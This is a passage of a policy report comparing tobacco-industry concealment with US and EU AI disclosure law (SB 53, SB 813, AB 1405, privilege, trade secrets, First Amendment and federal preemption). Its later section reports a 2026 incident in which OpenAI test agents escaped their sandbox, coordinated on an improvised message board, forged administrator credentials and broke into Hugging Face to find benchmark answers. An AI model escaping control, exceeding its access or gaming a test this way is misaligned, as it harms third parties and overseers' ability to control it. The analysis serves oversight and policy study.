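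Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes that in 2023 the Biden administration had already secured voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their models. Three years later, the main American arrangements for access to models were still voluntary, although the models had become far more capable.

Another weakness is that the reports go to the company's own directors under the terms NPR describes, which mention no duty to publish them or give them to the government. Senior people at the tobacco companies usually knew about the hazard already. Brown & Williamson's general counsel had already put it in writing, so an auditor's report to the board would have been another confidential document about it.

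Outside audits have some value because a company has less control over an outsider who knows something than over its own files. The company can't easily deny a finding that another firm has put in writing, and the auditor could later be a witness in court. If the company claimed to have passed an audit it had failed, SB 53's ban on false statements might apply. But auditors exposed few of the corporate frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, even though financial auditors work under much stricter laws than the accord's auditors will.

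### California's rules for auditors

California began to regulate outside auditors of AI on September 9, 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405.

SB 813 creates a type of officially recognised auditor called an "independent verification organization". The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria and the application process. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise and is free of the assessed company's control. It must also write procedures for suspending an organization that has conflicts of interest, misrepresents something in an audit report or has cybersecurity lapses.

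The company being assessed can pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. An auditor may still favor the company in the hope of being hired again, and SB 813 does not require companies to change auditors.

The law also does not require any company to have an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. Companies do get a modest incentive, because if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This might attract a company that expects a good result, but one that expects a bad result has reason to avoid creating a document that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand. The same fear led tobacco companies to limit their own research.

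Under SB 813, a recognised auditor must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after it is recognised. The report covers the auditor's methods and changes to its governance or funding, but does not have to include what the auditor found at any company. The bill also sets no duty to warn the state of a danger discovered during an audit. If the auditor's staff reported such a danger to the attorney general, SB 53 would not protect them, because it does not cover contractors.

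AB 1405 applies to a wider group. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Anyone who audits AI systems must register from 2029, but developers again have no duty to hire them, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Moses gives May 1, 2027 as the due date for the SB 813 criteria, eight months before the statute's deadline, perhaps because Newsom later ordered the audit laws to be sped up.

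Even on the earlier date, the six companies in the White House accord will have chosen their auditors before California decides who qualifies as an auditor, and about two years before the registry opens. Illinois has the reverse arrangement, since it requires audits.

Qualified people may also be hard to find. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI. The contributors to their report illustrate how small the field is. One writer has moved to the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a new field and do not make anyone dishonest, but they mean that auditors will often be checking the work of former colleagues or possible employers.

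### Would confidential testing have exposed the tobacco companies?

If Brown & Williamson had signed an agreement like CAISI's in 1963, government scientists would have received its cigarettes a month before they went on sale, with the filters removed on request, and would have kept their test results confidential.

Outside testers could have discovered how people smoke low-tar brands by watching some smokers for a few days, without any agreement with the companies. The FTC could have done this with cigarettes from any shop, but it relied on a smoking machine instead. Nobody in government knew what to look for, and they could have learned this from the companies' research.

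A month would not have been enough to establish that nicotine was addictive. DeNoble's experiments with rats took years, and Yeaman's memo relied on internal company research whose findings could not be learned by examining cigarettes. CAISI's agreements provide for sharing information as well as models, so a company might hand over such research, but one determined to hide it could share only the model.

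If the scientists had nevertheless learned that nicotine was addictive, confidentiality would have kept the finding from smokers. A government scientist with solid evidence could perhaps still have persuaded the Surgeon General's committee, without publishing anything about Brown & Williamson. The committee was writing its first report at the time, and it classed smoking as a habit and not an addiction. The best argument for confidential access is that it gives officials knowledge they can use in their own decisions. This argument assumes that the officials are allowed to pass the finding on and that someone acts on it. For years, nobody acted on DuPont's reports on GenX.

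Brown & Williamson would probably have refused to sign a voluntary agreement on government testing. Its lawyers were already worried about evidence reaching plaintiffs, and a government laboratory would have been a new source of it. AI developers have stronger reasons to cooperate, since many of their staff worry about the dangers and a government test can reassure customers. But a voluntary system is weakest when a company has found something that would seriously damage its business, because that is when it has the most reason to withdraw.

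Testing before release suits some hazards much better than others. In the earlier example, a developer discovers on January 10 that an internal model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. The institutes test cybersecurity well, and a tester given the model without its safeguards would have a good chance of finding the same ability. If the company gave officials the full 30 days before a June 1 release, they could start testing on May 2, 112 days after the discovery. If it never intended to release the model, the White House framework would set no fixed date for testing, although CAISI has evaluated models that remain unreleased.

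The chatbot that seriously harms one in 10,000 regular users would be far harder to catch. Testers observing 100 users would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing even one case. For a 95 percent chance, they would need to follow around 30,000 people for as long as the harm takes to develop. No institute could do this in a month. The developer, with 100 million users, might find the pattern in its own records, and so might an outside auditor with access to them. Whether the auditors hired by December 31 will have that access depends on their contracts with the companies.

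## Legal secrecy that the new rules leave in place

When a law requires disclosure, a company may refuse by claiming that a document contains legal advice or a trade secret. It may also challenge the law by arguing that it violates freedom of speech or that federal law overrides it. Tobacco and oil companies have used these arguments, and the AI rules leave all of them available.

### Research done for lawyers

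Attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice, and the related work-product doctrine protects material that a client or lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. Both rules are well justified, because a company that could not speak freely to its lawyers would get worse advice about how to obey the law.

Neither rule makes a fact secret. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers, but that employees must still answer questions about what happened. Tobacco companies tried to get around this limit by routing research through their lawyers and claiming privilege for it. If judges had accepted every such claim, a company could have hidden any study by having a lawyer order it.

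Judges can find it hard to decide whether a study helped a lawyer give advice or whether the company involved the lawyer to hide the study. A lawyer who cannot follow the science may need to hire an expert to explain it, and courts often protect that expert's work.

A client who uses a lawyer's services to commit a crime or fraud loses the privilege, even if the lawyer knew nothing about it. Plaintiffs can struggle to prove that this exception applies because the best evidence of the fraud is often in the documents the company is withholding. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed federal judges to read disputed documents privately once the party seeking them offers some evidence that they may reveal a fraud.

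Tobacco companies withheld documents for years despite this exception. In 1992 H. Lee Sarokin, a federal judge in New Jersey, read documents about the Council for Tobacco Research's special projects and found evidence of fraud. The appeals court set aside his ruling because the companies deserved a fuller hearing, and removed him from the case because his harsh comments about the industry made him look partial. In 1998 Kenneth Fitzpatrick, the judge in Minnesota's lawsuit, ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 documents that they had claimed were privileged. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene that April, and a congressional committee that had subpoenaed the documents soon put them online. The release came 44 years after the Frank Statement and took a lawsuit by a state government with the money to contest the privilege claims.

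The text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces does not mention attorney-client privilege. Suppose a developer's outside lawyers had hired the sixth team, the one that got past the biological safeguards, to advise the company on its legal liability. The developer could argue that this test fell outside its framework, so SB 53 did not require a public summary, and that the team's report was privileged. It would then have a plausible reason to withhold the report from the attorney general.

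The developer still could not lawfully announce that no tester had got past the safeguards. The sixth team's success is a fact, so the attorney general could ask the developer's engineers about it under oath, but would need some reason to ask.

Lawsuits over stolen customer data show how judges may treat such arrangements. After thieves stole card details from the retailer Target in 2013, the company ran two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers. A federal judge in Minnesota let Target keep most of the lawyers' investigation confidential. But in 2020, a court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a similar theft, although a law firm had commissioned it. Capital One already had a contract with the security firm for this kind of work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. The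 court concluded that the bank would have wanted much the same report even without the threat of lawsuits.

An AI developer that tests every model for biological risk would have trouble claiming that one of those tests was done only for its lawyers. A separate test, commissioned by outside lawyers and shown to very few people, would be easier to protect from disclosure, but limiting who sees it would also make it less useful to the engineers who could fix any problems it found.

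The fraud exception would help the attorney general against a developer that lied, but much less against one that stayed silent, because leaving a test out of a framework without mentioning it may not be fraud. California's courts also protect privileged communications more strongly than federal courts do. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the state's Supreme Court ruled that a judge generally cannot order a company to reveal a lawyer's communication to decide whether it is privileged. That rule would normally apply to SB 53 cases, since the attorney general would usually bring them in state court.

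SB 53 also does not address what an employee may do with a lawyer's memo. A safety researcher who is a covered employee could tell the attorney general that the safeguards had failed, but handing over a lawyer's memo describing the failure would be riskier.

EU law protects less of a company's legal correspondence. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), a competition case, the Court of Justice refused to protect a company's exchanges with its in-house lawyer from the Commission's investigators. If the same rule applies to the AI Act, which seems likely, a developer could not keep a test result from the Commission by sending it to its legal department. Exchanges with independent lawyers qualified in Europe would still be protected.

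### Cigarette recipes and training data

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, such as a recipe. Tobacco companies relied on trade secret protection when a 1996 Massachusetts law required them to list the additives in each brand in descending order by amount. The state's health department could publish the lists if it concluded that this could reduce risks to public health.

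In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit struck down the provisions for disclosing the lists. The Constitution forbids the government to take private property without paying for it, and the Supreme Court had ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property. Judge Juan Torruella's lead opinion reasoned that the companies had spent heavily to guard their recipes and could reasonably expect to keep them secret. Publication would destroy the recipes' value, because a competitor could copy a brand from its list.

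Torruella also thought that the state had not shown enough health benefit to justify this loss, since the law allowed publication wherever it "could" reduce a risk. Massachusetts argued that the companies had accepted the rule by choosing to sell cigarettes there. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument about pesticide makers, who submitted data knowing that the government might disclose it and received permission to sell a pesticide in return. Torruella did not consider the ordinary right to sell a lawful product a special benefit of that kind. Judge Kermit Lipez dissented.

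The ruling protects recipes much more than hazard research. In a footnote to *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court explained that publishing a company's data takes a trade secret if competitors use the data to improve their own products, but not if the company loses sales because the data reveals harmful side effects. By that reasoning, Philip Morris could have objected to publishing the recipe for Marlboro, but could not have kept a study of its smoke private merely because smokers would have found it alarming.

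xAI is now making the trade-secret argument against California. A state law called AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data since January 1, 2026. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it contains personal information. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists exemptions for security, aviation and defence systems, but the law has none for trade secrets.

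xAI sued at the end of December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement in March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he allowed xAI to sue because the state had not promised to leave it alone, but found its claim about property too abstract. To win on that claim, xAI had to show that the information it would have to reveal really consisted of trade secrets. As Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out, Bernal decided only that xAI had not met the standard for emergency relief, not that the law was constitutional.

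Hattingh notes in a commentary for LawAI that Anthropic and OpenAI published summaries, and xAI did too. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners and information from users. It seems unlikely that a competitor could copy a model from that. xAI argues more convincingly that the law is unclear about how much detail the state can demand, and that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

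Three appeals judges heard the case on November 18, 2026. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by November 28, so developers still have to post the summaries.

SB 53 avoids most of this dispute by letting developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Without that clause, a developer could have used *Reilly* to challenge the entire publication requirement. The law also allows redactions for other reasons, such as public safety, because a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone build one.

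The redaction clause covers only documents that a developer publishes, not the confidential filings it sends to the Office of Emergency Services. A trade secret can survive a confidential filing, whereas Massachusetts lost in *Reilly* over publication. When state officials pass incident reports to other government bodies, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets.

If courts follow the *Monsanto* footnote, a developer that blacked out a test result because it would frighten customers would be misusing the clause. Results that reveal a valuable method are harder cases. If the sixth team's report explained how the developer's safeguards work and which weakness the team exploited, the developer could reasonably remove that explanation and leave in the statement that the team succeeded. If it removed both, readers would see a redaction and a short justification, but only the attorney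 general could challenge the redaction in court.

### When a state can compel a company to speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts apply these limits less strictly to commercial speech, mainly advertising and other communications closely connected with a sale. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let a state require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in a lawyer's advertisement as long as the rule was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Other rules on commercial speech face intermediate scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the rule directly serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

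A rule that compels noncommercial speech usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and a rule narrowly designed to serve it. Few laws survive this test, so the choice of test often decides the case.

Cigarette companies used these rules against warning labels. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit threw out nine graphic warnings that the Food and Drug Administration wanted on packets, partly because it regarded the pictures as emotional appeals rather than simple facts. The agency wrote new warnings, and a different appeals court upheld them in 2024 as factual and uncontroversial.

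The most relevant new ruling for AI developers concerns California's climate disclosure laws, which Newsom signed in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions each year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged both laws in 2024, and ExxonMobil filed its own suit in October 2025.

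On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled on whether to block the laws while the Chamber's case continues. It treated three kinds of disclosure differently, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains:

- **A company's own emissions, and those from the energy it buys.** The court allowed this duty. It classed the reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about the company's own operations that matter to investors.
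- **Emissions by suppliers, customers and others in the company's value chain.** The court found this duty, due to begin in 2027, likely unconstitutional. Companies would have had to collect the data from others or estimate it from industry averages, and the connection with investors' decisions was too remote.
- **Climate-related financial risks.** The court found SB 261 likely unconstitutional as a whole. It would have made companies predict future laws and lawsuits and explain how climate change should influence their strategy.

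Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the court that "emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The court also credited studies supporting the state, which found that companies cut their emissions by about 7 to 8 percent when they had to report them. California had no comparable evidence for reports on other companies' emissions.

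California also argued that the laws would prevent companies from misleading consumers about their environmental record. The court rejected this because the state had not shown that companies routinely misled anyone when they discussed climate change. It added that lobbying against climate legislation while using green branding was not inherently misleading. A state that cites Exxon's advertisements to justify a disclosure law therefore needs evidence about the companies the law now covers.

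All three judges agreed that SB 261 probably fails. Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part and would have blocked both laws, according to the Reuters article *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). A lower court must now decide whether the invalid part of SB 253 can be separated from the rest. If it cannot, the surviving duty could fall too. The first reports on companies' own emissions were still due on November 10, the day after the ruling. WilmerHale expected a request for rehearing by a larger panel, due around November 23, and considered Supreme Court review possible.

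SB 53 contains duties of each kind. When a company begins to offer a model, it must publish a summary of what testers found when they tried to get the model's help with a weapon. That summary gives facts about the company's own product and closely resembles a product warning. Incident reports also cover facts about the company's own operations, and the public never sees them.

The framework is more open to a First Amendment challenge. A developer must describe how it decides which abilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how it would respond. A company could argue that these descriptions are predictions and value judgments on a contested political question, like those SB 261 required. It could also cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined hate speech and other disputed categories.

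California would have a good reply. SB 53 does not dictate an opinion, since it lets a developer choose its own approach and requires only that the developer describe and follow it. A framework also bears directly on how safe the product is to use. I think the state would have a better chance than it had with SB 261, but the framework requirement is still the part of SB 53 most likely to fail in court.

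If a court struck down the framework requirement, much of the rest of SB 53 would be weaker. Large developers could say that they had made no assessments under a framework and so had nothing to summarise, and the ban on misstating compliance with the framework would have no effect. The incident reports and employee protections could continue, because SB 53 has a clause that keeps its other provisions in force if a court strikes one down.

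The ban on false statements raises a separate First Amendment problem. The amendment does not protect false advertising, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals because it punished lies simply for being false. A developer could invoke *Alvarez* if the attorney general sued over a remark, perhaps on a podcast, that had little to do with selling anything. The state could answer that SB 53 covers only material statements about catastrophic risk, a far more serious matter than military medals.

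### Federal override

The tobacco industry benefited early from preemption, the constitutional rule that a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. The 1965 law that put the first federal warning on cigarette packets also stopped states from requiring any other statement about smoking and health on them. In 1969 Congress extended the ban to state requirements on cigarette advertising and promotion.

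The wording of the override determined how much it protected cigarette companies. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that the 1969 law blocked smokers' claims that later advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, but not their claims of fraud. Justice John Paul Stevens added that if a state required companies to disclose facts about smoking to a government agency, the 1969 law would not excuse them. In 1997, the First Circuit ruled that federal law did not displace Massachusetts's requirement that companies provide ingredient lists. The state lost five years later because of the trade-secret argument.

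Congress has considered overriding state AI laws several times. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that 36 state attorneys general opposed a later proposal to put an override in the annual defence bill.

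President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Justice Department set one up in January 2026. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override the states' rules.

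An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to challenge state laws in court. One argument proposed in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) by upholding a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, most of them raised in other states. The FCC's authority is also doubtful. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, and 23 others told the commission that it has no power over information services such as AI. The order had not displaced SB 53 by November 2026, when Newsom was proposing to strengthen the law. xAI, not the task force, brought the suit against the training-data law.

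A new act of Congress is the more serious possibility. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

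In September three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a stronger bill that would also override state AI laws. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and they had not published any text when Stan (2026) described the talks in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Later that month News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on the dangers of AI before the November elections.

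SB 53 gives way to federal law in several places. One clause states that the act does not apply where federal law preempts it, which would be true without the clause. A more unusual clause suspends the act where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A defence contract that forbade a company to discuss a model with anyone outside the federal government might therefore excuse the company from reporting an incident to California. The public might never see the contract, and so could not check the company's claim of a strict conflict.

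The word "strictly" should limit this clause, because a company that can comply with both the contract and the state law would still have to. The 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are also not legally binding, so they probably don't count as contracts under the clause. SB 53 defers less to local governments, overriding any rule on catastrophic risk from frontier developers that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025.

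### Which would do most damage

A win for xAI would do the least damage to hazard disclosure. Developers might no longer have to describe their training data, but SB 53 already lets them redact trade secrets. Legal privilege could do more harm in an individual case, because a developer could use it to withhold the one report that matters, but it cannot remove a duty to publish.

A broad free-speech ruling would be the hardest to reverse, because only the courts or a constitutional amendment could undo it. If judges treated every safety disclosure as compelled opinion, neither Congress nor the states could easily require developers to publish their risk assessments. The Ninth Circuit's November ruling makes such a ruling less likely, because the court accepted a duty to report facts about a company's own operations. Even a broad ruling would probably leave employee protections and confidential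 reports to regulators in place.

A federal law that overrode the state laws without replacing them would do the most damage. It could end the publication duties, incident reports and penalties for false statements in California, New York and Illinois. Depending on its wording, it could also remove SB 53's protections for employees and block the stronger rules that Newsom proposed in November. The EU would still receive reports from developers that sell there, but it publishes few of them.

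The Senate negotiators' plan might improve on the state laws if the final text kept public reporting and gave the government the power to stop a release. But if developers could meet federal requirements in private, they would have fewer public duties than they now have in California. The House draft's three-year limit on overriding state laws would reduce the damage, though an override that began in January 2027 would still suspend state rules until 2030.

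## What the 2026 incidents showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California's emergency officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion. The public still learned who was responsible eight days after it ended, but not because of the state's reporting rule.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

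The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company already sold, played a smaller part. The agents got out of their sealed environment through a flaw in internal software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

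Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

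The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, so what its staff knew before July 16 is the company's own account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Agents in training leave each other messages and reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue | On-call staff at OpenAI |
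| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server, and take it offline | OpenAI's incident responders |
| July 6 | OpenAI reports the software flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software. Testing resumes the next day | JFrog, about the flaw |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion and stops it | Hugging Face, but not whose agents they were |
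| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected | |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI's incident responders |
| July 20 | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible | Both companies |
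| July 21 | OpenAI announces its part in the intrusion | The public |

SB 53 required none of these disclosures. Hugging Face said it would contact affected parties "as required", which probably refers to data-breach laws and contracts. A European Commission official said OpenAI also notified the Commission before making its public announcement, though lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers tests of this kind.

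On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That account fits the July 19 alert, but it left out the signs in late May and the alerts of June 27 and July 5. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. On July 28, OpenAI added seven points to its announcement, alongside a 23-page report from Hugging Face that Fortune described.

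OpenAI's technical report, which followed a presentation at the Black Hat security conference in August, is much more candid. It discloses the June 27 decision to let the test continue and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that on July 5 the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. By OpenAI's account, the warning had not reached the people who could have acted on it, whereas Brown & Williamson's general counsel had himself written that nicotine was addictive.

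### Why the state did not require a report

On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, which published Pho's article. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the state's conclusion is easy to understand for three of them.

Unauthorized access to or theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The agents took credentials, data and code from Hugging Face. Neither company has described a theft of frontier model weights, and nobody was hurt.

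The intrusion meets only part of the statute's definition of harm from a catastrophic risk. It was a cyberattack by models acting without meaningful human oversight, and the models had also escaped their developer's control. The statute lists both causes. But the risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the intrusion fell far short of both thresholds.

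The event fits the category "loss of control of a frontier model" almost exactly, but that category also requires death or bodily injury. The same escape would have been reportable if the agents had broken into a hospital and a patient had been hurt.

Deception of the developer is the only category that requires no harm, and it gives the best argument that OpenAI should have reported. The agents got around OpenAI's network controls and forged administrator credentials. OpenAI could answer that the agents bypassed its controls openly and never tried to mislead anyone, though the forged credentials make that distinction a thin one. It could also point out that the law excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of the people running it. The remaining requirement is a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a successful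 attack on another company's production systems is fairly strong evidence of that.

Hattingh considers it "far from clear" whether the intrusion was reportable. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped.

Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead, and Wiener is probably right. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Such incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request.

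Even if SB 53 had covered the intrusion, the usefulness of its 15-day reporting deadline would have depended on what counted as discovery, which the law does not define. If the 15 days began when an OpenAI team noticed the unauthorized internet access around May 26, the report would have been due around June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. If they began on June 27, it would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the attack, and if they began on July 5, it would have been due on July 20, one day before OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly. If discovery meant recognising the link with Hugging Face, the report could have come as late as August 4.

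The public would not have seen the report, which goes through Cal OES's confidential channel. CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. Still, a confidential report in June could have prompted an official to ask why the tests were continuing.

OpenAI may have had to mention the danger in its periodic summary of risks from internal use. That duty covers models a company never releases and applies even if no one has been hurt, but the summary is confidential. The law might have protected an employee on the team that noticed the agents in May who reported them to the attorney general, but only if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the agents posed a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. That would have been hard to show from unauthorized internet access during a training run, before anyone knew how it would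 end.

### Attempts to widen the definition

OpenAI published its request for a stronger law on August 21. It wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and it wanted developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. Constantin reported that the company defined such incidents narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

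This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It is much less certain to cover the warning on July 5, when the agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own servers. OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal security, but a duty to protect a server would not by itself require a company to tell the state when that protection fails. A report would have been most useful before a third party was involved.

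Governor Newsom's September 18 order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), was broader. It asked the Government Operations Agency to recommend by November 16 whether reportable incidents should include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", covering those developers had recently disclosed. The agency also had to consider placing independent verifiers inside laboratories, having them check the documents developers file, and requiring a way to shut a model down.

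*Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) cites the Hugging Face attack as the kind of event the new definition should cover and notes that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. The governor's office consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. Its recommendations, released on November 18, include wider incident reporting.

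*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations by December 1. Newsom planned another order for the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws the legislature had not yet passed. A special session would let the laws take effect immediately, but a new legislature was due to be sworn in on December 7 and Newsom was about to leave office. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law. More than four months after the intrusion, a repeat would still fall below the threshold as the state interprets it.

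### The attorney general's suit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating OpenAI after the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two areas of state law, neither of which requires 50 deaths. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers a whole community.

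Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Other OpenAI agents allegedly attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that hold health information. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

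Bonta also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The complaint states that the company responded to subpoenas with public material, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

The complaint makes these allegations "on information and belief", and the court has yet to test them. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

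The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control. It might include agents that opened a forbidden web page and did nothing else. OpenAI said on July 28 that it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion, and that statement and the figure could both be true. But the public learned the number because the attorney general investigated and sued, not through SB 53's reporting rules or OpenAI's voluntary reports.

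If Bonta can prove the claim about the subpoenas, OpenAI's conduct would meet this report's definition of concealment, since the attorney general could act on the findings. This would be true even if the company was open about its most famous incident. Legal privilege may also become an issue. According to OpenAI's technical report, outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were assisting its lawyers. Capital One used a similar arrangement and lost its claim of privilege over the resulting report. OpenAI has published many of the facts, so a privilege dispute would probably concern the experts' underlying work and the incidents it has not described.

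Judging by the laws cited at the top of the complaint, the suit does not seek the penalty in SB 53. SB 53 could still become part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice. Bonta's claim that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies is similar to a claim under SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

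At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot, which they say has harmed children and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model. The alleged harms affect one person at a time, which SB 53 does not cover, and the states are suing under other laws.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

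In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law's rule on frameworks by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as its first with "high" ability in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's published framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model from acting on its own against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

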